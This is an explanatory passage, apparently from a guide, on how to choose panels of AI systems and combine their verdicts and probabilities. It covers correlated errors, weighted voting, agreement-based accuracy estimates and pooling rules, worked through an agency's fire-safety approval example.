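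Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

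Still, stronger models can be the better choice even if they make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. The best applicants were more likely to find jobs when each firm used the latest model from one of five companies than when firms picked models at random. The latest models made more similar mistakes, but in this simulation their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

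Models can all get a question wrong without giving the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. Depending on the question, between about 23% of the models (roughly what random choice would produce) and 100% chose the most popular wrong answer. When the answers were scattered, the disagreement would at least have been a warning to a user.

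### Estimating the shared error

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, combines both kinds of similarity in a formula for the rate of unanimous wrong answers. It has three inputs:

- a, the members' average accuracy;
- r, the average correlation between two members' errors;
- s, the chance that a member who is wrong gives the one wrong answer that tends to attract the others.

In Liu's model, every question has its own difficulty, and each member answers it independently with the same chance of being right. Members' errors are correlated because some questions are harder than others, and r determines how much the difficulty varies. With k members and c = 1/r − 1, the chance that all of them give the same wrong answer is:

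sᵏ × [(1 − a)c / c] × [((1 − a)c + 1) / (c + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)c + k − 1) / (c + k − 1)]

For three members with a = 0.7, r = 0.4 and s = 0.8, c is 1.5 and (1 − a)c is 0.45. The chance that the first member is wrong is 0.45/1.5 = 0.30. The chance that the second is wrong if the first is wrong is 1.45/2.5 = 0.58, and the chance that the third is wrong if the other two are wrong is 2.45/3.5 = 0.70. Multiplying these gives a 12.2% chance that all three are wrong. If they are, the chance that they all give the same wrong answer is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so the shared error is about 6.2%. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.3³ × 0.8³, or about 1.4%.

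In the same model, with these inputs, all three members are right at once 50% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right about 89% of the time, compared with 96% if the errors were independent. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the 89% falls to 80%.

Correlation also reduces the benefit of voting. If five independent members are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If r is 0.4, Liu's model gives 72.9%, so the majority is only 2.9 points more accurate than a single member, instead of 13.7.

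Liu tested predictions of this kind on seven benchmarks. With a single value of s, the formula predicted that the panel would be unanimously wrong on 41% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test, but the actual figure was 14.3%. Liu then allowed for several popular wrong answers instead of one. With this change, predictions of shared errors were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points, down from 4.6, and predictions of the panel's accuracy were off by an average of 2.8.

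In these tests, all the inputs to the formula, which Liu calls "parameter-free", came from the same answers as the results they predicted. The close fit therefore shows that a few numbers can describe a panel well, but not that they can be used to predict its results on a new kind of question. In a stricter test, Liu took the pattern of wrong answers from the other six benchmarks, but still took a and r from the benchmark being predicted. The predictions of accuracy were just as good.

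### Why the two papers seem to conflict

Liu's July 2026 paper is much more favourable to panels than Kohli's. Its panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a vote with one answer from each model was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a vote among 32 answers from Qwen3-235B alone.

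| | Kohli | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 9 models, 7 families | 4 models, 4 families |
| Average error correlation | 0.33 to 0.44, depending on the test | 0.47 |
| Effective votes | 2.0 to 2.5 | about 1.7 |
| Form of answer | two or three options | mostly open |
| Main comparison | the best member | one model asked repeatedly |

The two papers are consistent about independence. Liu's models were, if anything, more correlated than Kohli's. They did better than repeated answers from one model because those answers were even more correlated, at 0.68. At that correlation, four answers are equivalent to only 1.3 independent votes.

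Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Qwen3-235B was not a strong model on these problems, and Liu also reports results for a stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.2. A vote among 12 DeepSeek answers was right on 63.3% of the 2024 problems, only two problems out of 30 behind the panel. On the 2025 competition, DeepSeek alone scored 53.3% and the panel scored 43.3%. The panel led on the other five benchmarks by 0.1 to 8.1 points.

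Liu also compared the panel with repeated answers from each of its four members, averaging the four results so that both sides had equally accurate voters. Using different models added between 12.5 and 16.7 points on the 2024 competition, depending on the number of votes. On the 2025 competition and the science benchmark GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. With the same number of votes, different models usually do better than repeated answers from one, but the large gain comes from a single set of 30 problems.

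Neither paper gives good reason to expect a panel to beat its best member. Liu concedes that voting doesn't beat the best member when the members' strengths are very unequal. On a programming benchmark, the panel scored 90.9% and its best member scored 93.3%.

The answer format also explains part of the difference. Suppose five independent members are each right 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. On an open question where no two wrong answers match, the right answer gets the most votes whenever at least two members give it, which happens 91.3% of the time. Mathematics problems are closer to the open case, and Kohli's tests, which have two or three options, are closer to the yes-or-no case.

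A panel can still agree on a wrong answer when the questions are open. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Liu's panel was wrong 2.7% of the time, and about half of those errors were unanimous, though some may be faults in the answer key. Grading open answers also causes errors. Of the six unanimous errors that Liu examined on GPQA, two were correct answers in a different format. Liu describes GPQA as matched by letter, but the examples in the paper are open answers, such as "1900 kJ/mol".

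The type of task matters mainly because it affects how many misconceptions the models share. When all four of Liu's models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The four real shared errors on GPQA came from habits the models shared, such as reporting an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

The agency's question has only two possible answers, which is the worst format for a vote because two systems that are both wrong must give the same answer. The agency would learn more by asking each system for the fire resistance time it calculates and the limit it applies, since two wrong systems may then give different numbers.

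### A precedent from software engineering

Engineers had hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make independent errors. In *N-version programming*, several versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

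Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

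The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from having the same teacher. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. Alternatively, testing may remove the unusual mistakes and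 leave the common ones.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the work, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method's other great drawback was its cost, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper and people have begun to experiment with them again, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, but the lower cost does not make the versions fail independently.

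### Selecting members on a trial set

An institution can measure independence with a *trial set*, a collection of questions whose answers it knows. The agency could use 200 products that the laboratory has tested. To calculate the correlation between two systems' errors, it takes the share of questions that both got wrong, subtracts the product of their error rates, e₁ and e₂, and divides the result by √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

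Suppose A and B are each wrong on 80 of the 200 products, and both are wrong on 56. The correlation between their errors is (0.28 − 0.16)/0.24 = 0.5. If C's errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs, the three votes for approval count as 1.5 independent votes. Now suppose D is wrong on 40 products, E on 50, and both on 14. The correlation between their errors is about 0.12, so the two votes against approval count as about 1.8 independent votes. The side with fewer systems therefore has more independent votes, even before the agency accounts for D and E being right more often.

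The agency can choose its panel in these steps:

1. Collect a few hundred questions that resemble the real ones, and set aside about a third of them for the final check. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled down at 200 to 300 questions. Very accurate systems need more, because the estimate depends on the number of mistakes. If two systems are each right 95% of the time, one more shared mistake in 200 questions raises their correlation by about 0.1.

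2. Put the questions to every candidate separately, in the same form and with the same documents that the agency will use later. The candidates must not see one another's answers, since discussion makes them less independent.

3. Rank the candidates by accuracy and be wary of weak ones, however unusual their mistakes are. A system that is wrong in its own way still casts wrong votes.

4. Calculate the error correlation for every pair and, if there are more than two possible answers, how often the pair gives the same wrong one. Where two candidates are close copies of each other, keep the more accurate one. Company names are no substitute for this step.

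5. Start with the most accurate candidate and try small panels around it, using the voting rule that the agency intends to use. Liu found that panels with less correlated errors tended to gain more over their best member. An odd number of members avoids ties on yes-or-no questions. There is rarely a reason to go far beyond five, since the best five of Kohli's nine models were worth 2.17 votes and all nine were worth 2.18.

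6. Test the chosen panel on the questions set aside, against the candidate that was most accurate on the others. If the panel isn't clearly better, use that candidate for the verdict. The other members may still be useful for flagging doubtful cases.

7. Repeat the measurements when a provider replaces a model or the agency starts asking a different kind of question.

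## Combining verdicts by vote

The agency has chosen its panel and now needs a rule for combining five verdicts into one. A simple majority vote requires only the verdicts. Some rules also require each member's accuracy, the rate at which members agree with one another, or a record of past disputes with known outcomes.

### Majority vote and its ties

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a majority vote is the best possible rule when the voters are equally accurate, their errors are independent and no answer is more likely than another beforehand. Majority voting also needs no answer key, which is one reason *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) recommends it for labelling large collections of text. The study compared human labels with the majority vote of 11 language models sorting texts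 from four collections. The vote did best at sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, scoring 0.987 out of 1 on a measure that weights every class equally.

Even an odd-sized panel can tie if a member declines to answer or there are more than two options. With three options, for example, five members can split two, two and one. De-Marcos and colleagues break ties by taking the alphabetically first answer, Ai and colleagues choose at random in their simulations, and Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, count a tie as a mistake.

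Breaking ties alphabetically gives the same result every time, but it would favour "does not meet" over "meets". A random choice avoids that bias, but a manufacturer could get a different verdict if the agency ran the vote again. An agency would do better to follow the member with the best record or to treat the tie as unresolved.

The treatment of ties also affects comparisons between rules. Nee and colleagues counted the plain vote's ties as mistakes. Weighted votes rarely tie, so up to 2.7 of the 7.6 points they gained from weighting may have come from breaking those ties.

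### Weighting votes by accuracy

More accurate members' votes should count for more. For two options, the right weight follows from the rules of probability. Suppose a member is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct. It votes "meets" with probability p if the product meets the standard and with probability 1 − p if it doesn't. A vote for "meets" therefore multiplies the odds that the product meets the standard by p/(1 − p).

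The multipliers of several members can be multiplied together if the members are *conditionally independent*. This means that, once the correct answer is fixed, one member's vote says nothing more about another's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote gets a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

and the side with the larger total wins. The economists Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule is more accurate under these conditions. A member that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

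In the agency's case, A, B and C voted for approval and are each right 60% of the time, so each of their votes multiplies the odds that the product meets the standard by 1.5, and the three together multiply them by 3.375. D's and E's votes against approval multiply the odds that it does not meet the standard by 4 and 3, or by 12 together. If the product was as likely to pass as to fail before anyone voted, the odds are 12 to 3.375 that it does not meet the standard, a probability of 78%, even though the systems voted three to two for approval.

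The agency doesn't need exact accuracies to get this result. Giving D and E two votes each and A, B and C one each gives the same verdict as the exact weights for every possible split. The panel follows D and E when they agree and the majority of A, B and C when they disagree. If errors are independent, this rule is right 82.7% of the time, compared with 80% for D alone and 79.9% for the plain majority.

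If A, B and C are copies of one system, their three votes provide only as much information as one. The odds become 12 to 1.5, and the probability that the product fails rises to 89%. Weights based on accuracy alone do not account for this, and correlated errors limit how much information any weighting can extract from a panel.

The starting odds matter too. If 90% of the products that reach the agency meet the standard, the odds begin at 9 to 1 in favour. After the votes they are 30.4 to 12, and the chance that the product fails is only 28%. The kind of mistakes a member makes also matters more when the mix of cases is uneven. Suppose D rejects 95% of bad products but also 35% of good ones. On an even mix it is still right 80% of the time, but its vote against a product multiplies the odds of failure by 0.95/0.35, or 2.7, instead of 4. Its vote for a product multiplies the odds that the product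 meets the standard by 0.65/0.05, or 13.

Ai and colleagues extend the weights to questions with K options. If a member that is wrong is equally likely to choose any of the K − 1 wrong options, the weight becomes

ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p))

Agreement between weaker members is stronger evidence when a question has more options, because independent members are then less likely to make the same mistake. On a yes-or-no question, one member with 80% accuracy outweighs two who agree and have 60% accuracy each, by 4 to 2.25. With four options, the two weaker members outweigh the stronger one by 20.25 to 12.

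That last step is unreliable for language models, which often choose the same wrong option. Ai and colleagues shuffle the options so that every wrong position is equally likely, but models can still favor the same wrong answer wherever it appears. Shuffling also discards information about how common each answer is. That doesn't matter when the options are arbitrary letters, but an agency that knows its usual pass rate should use it.

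Ai and colleagues also relax the independence assumption by letting questions differ in difficulty, so that members tend to fail on the same ones. The best rule in this extended model is still a weighted vote, with weights that depend on each member's ability. But they assume that no member ever does worse than guessing, which excludes misleading questions, where most of the panel shares a misconception.

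### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Accuracy weights normally require questions with known answers. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the members' error rates from their answers alone. It works like this:

1. For every question, take each answer's share of the votes as a first estimate of the probability that it is correct.
2. Using these probabilities, estimate how often each member gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. Estimate also how common each correct answer is.
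3. Treat these estimates as true, and use them to calculate new probabilities for every question, in the same way as with the accuracy weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Independent members who agree often must be accurate. Two members with accuracies x and y agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate on two-option questions is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Doubling this rate and subtracting 1 gives (2x − 1)(2y − 1), which one can call their *excess agreement*. It is 0 if either member guesses at random and 1 if both are always right.

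Suppose A and D agree on 56% of products, A and E on 55%, and D and E on 65%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives excess agreements of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.30. If x is the proportion of products D gets right, then (2x − 1)² is 0.12 × 0.30 / 0.10, or 0.36, so D is right 80% of the time if it does better than chance. The same calculation, which doesn't require testing any products, gives 60% for A and 75% for E.

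The calculation gives wrong accuracies when members share errors. If A and B are copies, they agree on every product and their excess agreement is 1. The calculation from A, B and D then gives an accuracy of 100% for A and 56% for D. The method of Dawid and Skene has the same problem. If A, B and C are all copies, they form the majority on every product, and the repeated steps raise their estimated accuracy to 100%. The estimates for D and E end up at 56% and 55%. The panel then gives the copies' answer every time and is right on 60% of products, 20 points worse than D alone.

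Most real panels are less extreme. Ai and colleagues tested 16 panels, each with one model from each of four families, on three tasks. The Dawid–Skene method beat a plain majority in 46 of the 48 combinations of panel and task. De-Marcos and colleagues, however, cite earlier annotation studies in which a plain majority did better with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. The two findings are compatible because half the models tested by Ai and colleagues were deliberately weak, which gives a method that identifies the good members more to gain.

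### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed another rule in 2017, for cases in which most people are wrong. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, and then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong. Suppose 65% answer yes but people predict on average that 75% will. The rule then chooses the correct answer, "no", because it is surprisingly popular, with 35% instead of the expected 25%.

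Ai and colleagues adapt the surprisingly popular rule to language models by replacing the predictions with the rates at which the models have agreed on other questions. They also propose an inverse rule, which calculates the expected votes as if each model had given a different answer. With two equally likely options, both rules reduce to weighted votes. If g is a model's average excess agreement with the other models, its vote has a weight of 1 − g under the surprisingly popular rule, 1 under a plain majority, and 1 + g under the inverse rule.

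In an example from the paper, two models are always right and two guess at random. The accurate models always agree, so g is 1/3 for each of them and 0 for the guessers. When both guessers give the same wrong answer, the surprisingly popular rule picks it by 2 to 1.33, while the inverse rule picks the right answer by 2.67 to 2.

If errors are independent, the members that agree most with the others are the most accurate, and the surprisingly popular rule takes weight away from them. Ai and colleagues add that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in human crowds. This claim is harder to accept, because Kohli and others found that models often make the same mistakes. Ai and colleagues also prove that the inverse rule beats the majority and that the majority beats the surprisingly popular rule, but their proof concerns the average margin of votes for the correct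 answer rather than accuracy.

In a simulation, four independent models with accuracies between 60% and 90% answered questions with two options. The majority vote was right on 85.1% of questions, the surprisingly popular rule on 79.9% and the inverse rule on 90.5%. The best model alone was right on 90.3%, and a vote with weights based on the models' true accuracies was right on 91.4%.

The inverse rule makes only a small correction, because with two options and independent members no weight can be more than twice another. In the agency's case it still favours approval, by 3.2 to 2.3, whereas the accuracy weights favour rejection. It also gives copies extra weight when they agree. If A, B and C are copies, the total for approval rises to 4.7, against 2.3 for rejection.

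A better use of agreement rates is to estimate accuracies from them and put these into the weights for K options. Ai and colleagues did this for older models such as GPT-4o and Phi-4. The tasks were choosing the better of two chatbot replies (UltraFeedback), a general knowledge test (MMLU) and predicting whether mothers in an Indian health programme would listen to the next recorded message (ARMMAN). These are the results for the panel with the strongest model from each family:

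| Task | Majority | Inverse rule | Estimated-accuracy weights | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat the majority vote in 47 of the 48 combinations of panel and task, and the inverse rule beat it in 46. The largest gain, 14.2 points, came on the health task from a panel of Phi-4 and three weak models. The weighted vote scored 84.30% with that panel and exactly the same with three other panels that included Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, probably because the weights made Phi-4 so dominant that the other votes no longer mattered. Finding a strong member without an answer key is useful, but it isn't evidence that the panel was more accurate than that member.

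Shared errors remained hard to correct. On 13,886 knowledge questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, the majority was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7%, and the weighted vote 24.8%.

On UltraFeedback, the surprisingly popular rule beat the majority with 15 of 16 panels, often by almost as much as the inverse rule did. The theory can't explain why both rules gained, because it predicts that they take opposite sides whenever four models split two against two. Both may have gained because some models favour options in a particular position, and the rules partly cancel this bias when they subtract the expected votes. GPT-3.5, for example, chose option A on 76% of the health questions. On the knowledge test, the surprisingly popular rule lost to the majority with all 16 panels.

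### One vote per model family

When several members come from the same family, a simple correction is to give each family one vote. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested this with 17 models from eight families, all of which answer questions about images. Five of the models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL. On the largest benchmark, the average correlation between two models was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, presumably in part because Bugaud's panel included several retrained versions of the same model.

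Bugaud first took an accuracy-weighted vote within each family and then a weighted vote among the families. The table compares this rule with others on general questions about photographs (VQAv2), questions about text in images (TextVQA) and questions that combine several facts about a scene (GQA).

| Rule | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Plain majority | 86.25% | 85.67% | 63.72% |
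| Accuracy weights | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| One vote per family | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
| Reduced weight for large families | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |
| Learned scoring of answers | 87.38% | 86.48% | 66.47% |

Giving each family one vote did worse than plain accuracy weights on two of the three benchmarks. Bugaud stresses the method's success on "misleading" questions, which the best model got right and the ordinary weighted vote got wrong. The method answered 18% to 26% of these correctly. But they were selected because the ordinary vote had failed on them, so no other rule could have done worse on them. On VQAv2 they made up 2.5% of all questions. Answering 26% of them correctly raised overall accuracy by about 0.65 points, while a loss of 1.5 points on the far more common easy questions lowered it by about 0.7.

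The rule loses accuracy because it gives weak families too much influence. On TextVQA, one family's only model was right on 46% of questions, while the five Qwen models included the best at reading text. Bugaud's softer correction divides each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4, and also favours families with a strong member. Without that quality adjustment, five models from one family together count as about 2.6 models, instead of five or one. The correction beat the ordinary weights on all three benchmarks, but by no more than 0.31 points. Bugaud calculated the weights from the test questions, which may slightly inflate the results.

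The learned method gained more. It estimates each leading candidate answer's chance of being correct from features such as how many models and model families gave that answer and how accurate those models are. On GQA it beat the best member by 2.2 points, whereas the ordinary weighted vote scored below that member. The method needs thousands of questions with known answers, and Bugaud chose some of its settings on the same data.

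### Learning when to overturn a majority

A learned rule can also keep majority voting and look only for cases where the majority is probably wrong. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and then discuss their answers for two rounds. The models still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them (about a quarter). Always choosing the minority answer on these questions would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 percentage points.

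He et al. trained a small statistical model, built from decision trees, to estimate the chance that the minority was right. It used 22 features of the discussion, such as whether the minority kept its position, how often the others endorsed each side's reasoning and how highly GPT-4o rated the two arguments. The system overturned the majority only if the estimated chance exceeded a threshold. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, a net gain of 30 questions, or 1.71 percentage points in accuracy. When GPT-4o read the discussions and made the decision instead, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

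The gain is probably somewhat overstated. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, using the same predictions they then scored, and they acknowledge the risk of overfitting. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, also chosen after the fact, the gain was 1.08 points. Eleven of the 39 correct reversals came from school arithmetic, where discussion can expose a clear mistake. On a test of pronouns, the system reversed only one decision. The comparison also omits an accuracy-weighted vote, which is simpler and needs far less data.

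### Weighting repeated answers from one model

An institution can ask one model several times and take the most common answer, instead of asking several models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied how well this works for models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can answer with this reasoning on or off, so each could be compared with and without it. Every model answered each of 1,171 questions eight times.

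Reasoning made models' wrong answers more alike. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B matched rose from 38% to 51%, and on four-option science questions it rose from 65% to 77%. This chance rose in all ten comparisons, across two models and five benchmarks. Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another, so reasoning weakens it on questions that a model usually gets wrong. But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half of a model's answers were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%.

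Althoubi then tried to improve on the plain vote by giving more weight to answers that seemed more reliable, based on signs such as their length or the probability the model assigned to their words. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods with eight model configurations on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting significantly after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

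In Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer counted in favour of the answer being correct when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on, so a weight that helps in one setting could do harm in the other.

The eight answers in these results came from one model and had the same expected accuracy, so the results don't count against weighting votes by accuracy in a panel of different models. They also don't rule out every gain within a single model. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups. The more a group's answers agreed, the more of its vote it kept, and the rest went to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy on 12,032 questions from 40.7% to 42.2%. The baseline was a vote among the 16 groups with ties counted as mistakes, so a plain vote among all 128 answers might have narrowed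 the gap.

### How much labelled data each rule needs

The choice of rule depends largely on how many questions with known answers the institution has. The boundaries below are rough, since they also depend on how unequal the members are.

| Known answers | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| None, and few past questions | Plain majority, with a tie rule fixed in advance |
| None, but hundreds of past questions | Weights estimated from agreement, after removing near copies |
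| About 50 | Exclude weak members, and give clearly better ones two votes |
| About 200 or more | Accuracy weights, with close copies sharing one vote |
| Many hundreds of labelled disagreements | A learned rule for overturning the majority |

A measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about six points with 50 questions and about three with 200. Fifty questions are usually enough to tell a member with 80% accuracy from one with 60%, but not from one with 75%. Small trial sets also produce extreme weights, since a member that gets 20 out of 20 right would receive an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to every record lowers that member's estimated accuracy to 95% and its weight to about 3.

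Labelled disagreements are much harder to collect than labelled questions, because the systems agree on many questions and a learned rule gains nothing from those. He and colleagues needed 1,754 questions to obtain 686 disputes, and for one benchmark they had only 33. The agency's 200 tested products are enough to set accuracy weights and check whether A, B and C are near copies, but too few to teach a system when to overrule a three-to-two majority.

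## Combining probabilities and estimates

A vote counts "probably meets the standard" and "almost certainly meets it" as the same answer. The agency's five systems also gave probabilities, and *pooling* combines several probabilities into one. The choice of pooling rule also matters, because the usual ways of averaging these five numbers give results on different sides of 50%.

### Three averages

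The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of members: (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.15 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.48.

The *median* is the middle value once the probabilities are in order. For 0.15, 0.20, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.70, it is 0.65.

The *log-odds mean* turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and averages the natural logarithms of those odds. It then converts the average back into a probability.

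| System | Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.18 | −1.73 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The average of the last column is −0.16, which corresponds to odds of 0.85 and a probability of 0.46.

The median works much like a vote. It doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from the middle one, so it returns a number from the larger camp. If C changed its answer from 0.65 to 0.20, the median would change by the same amount, while the mean would drop only from 0.48 to 0.39. The median is useful when a member occasionally gives an extreme number, but it is unstable when a panel splits into two camps, as this one does.

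The log-odds mean gives much more influence to answers near 0 or 1 than the arithmetic mean does. If D had said 0.001 instead of 0.15, the arithmetic mean would be 0.45 and the log-odds mean 0.23. A single answer of exactly 0 forces the log-odds mean to 0, unless another member says 1. Using the rule therefore means assuming that members who give extreme answers have good reason to.

The arithmetic mean is the probability one would get by picking a member at random and trusting its estimate. It suits a panel in which some members are right but nobody knows which ones.

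None of the three would lead the agency to approve the product in this case. Given the agency's costs, approval has a lower expected cost than rejection only if the probability is above 83%.

### Extremizing

A group should sometimes be more confident than its most confident member, but averaging the members' probabilities cannot produce that result. *Extremizing* moves a pooled probability away from 0.5. The usual method multiplies the mean log odds by a factor greater than 1, then converts the result back to a probability.

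Suppose five well-calibrated systems each estimate a 70% chance that a product will pass, each has different evidence, and products are as likely to pass as to fail. Each estimate multiplies the odds of passing by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. As in the accuracy-weighted vote, these multipliers are multiplied together, so the odds become 2.33⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. Multiplying the mean log odds by five gives the same result. Any average would give 70%, which is far too low.

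Now suppose all five read the same test report. Four of the answers add no information, so 70% is correct. Extremizing to 98.6% would count the same report five times and worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29. It would also make a shared error worse. If the report was misleading and such products pass only half the time, extremizing would worsen the expected score from 0.29 to 0.49.

Most panels are somewhere in between. In a simple model, the members' log odds follow a normal distribution for each outcome, and every pair of members has the same correlation r given the outcome. If the members are also calibrated and the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the best factor for k members is k/(1 + (k − 1)r). This is also the formula for the effective number of votes.

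For the agency, the factor matters more than the choice between the arithmetic and log-odds means. A factor of 1 leaves the log-odds mean at 46%. A correlation of 0.4 gives a factor of 1.9 and a probability of 42%. Full independence gives a factor of 5 and a probability of 31%. The accuracy-weighted vote also assumed independence but gave 22%, because it used the systems' past accuracies instead of their stated probabilities.

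Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that some researchers recommend averaging members' log odds when the members are well calibrated and conditionally independent. But under those conditions, if the starting odds are even, the rules of probability call for adding the log odds instead of averaging them.

Research on human forecasters supports extremizing. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites two reasons from a 2014 paper by Baron and others. One is that group members hold partly different information. The other is that the probability scale stops at 0 and 1, so random error in a very confident forecast mostly pushes it toward the middle.

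Extremizing away from 0.5 can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 90% of products pass, and five systems with different evidence each estimate an 80% chance that a product will pass. Each system's evidence lowers the odds of passing from 9:1 to 4:1. Combined, the evidence lowers them to about 0.16:1, a probability of 13.5%. Extremizing away from 0.5 would raise the estimate above 80%. The right starting point is the usual pass rate, which each system has already counted once in its estimate.

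### What linear and logarithmic pooling cannot both keep

The arithmetic mean is a form of *linear pooling*, and the log-odds mean is a form of *logarithmic pooling*. Each has a desirable property that the other lacks.

Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling, as long as the members' weights add up to 1. Suppose A puts the probability of passing at 0.70 and D puts it at 0.15, and a test result then doubles the odds for both. If the agency takes the arithmetic mean first and then updates, it gets 0.60. If each system updates first, the mean is 0.54. The log-odds mean is 0.56 in either order.

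Linear pooling gives the same result no matter how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose two systems both give a product a 60% chance of passing. One puts the chance of failure from flames at 35% and from smoke at 5%, and the other reverses these figures. Logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes gives a 69% chance of passing, while linear pooling gives 60%.

When there are three or more possible outcomes, the only pooling rules with both properties are those that copy a single system's probabilities. The agency should therefore fix the list of outcomes before using logarithmic pooling, and give every system all the evidence before using linear pooling.

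### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for weighting experts' estimates by their record is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Risk analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. Unlike in the Delphi method, experts don't see one another's estimates.

The experts first answer *calibration questions*, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

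The *calibration score* measures how well the actual shares match. If sᵢ is the share of true values in interval i, pᵢ the expected share and N the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives this probability approximately.

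Suppose two experts each estimate the fire resistance of 20 products. For the first expert, four true values fall outside the stated ranges, two above and two below, and the rest split evenly around the middle estimates, which gives a calibration score of 0.62. For the second, ten fall outside, five above and five below, and the score is 0.00014.

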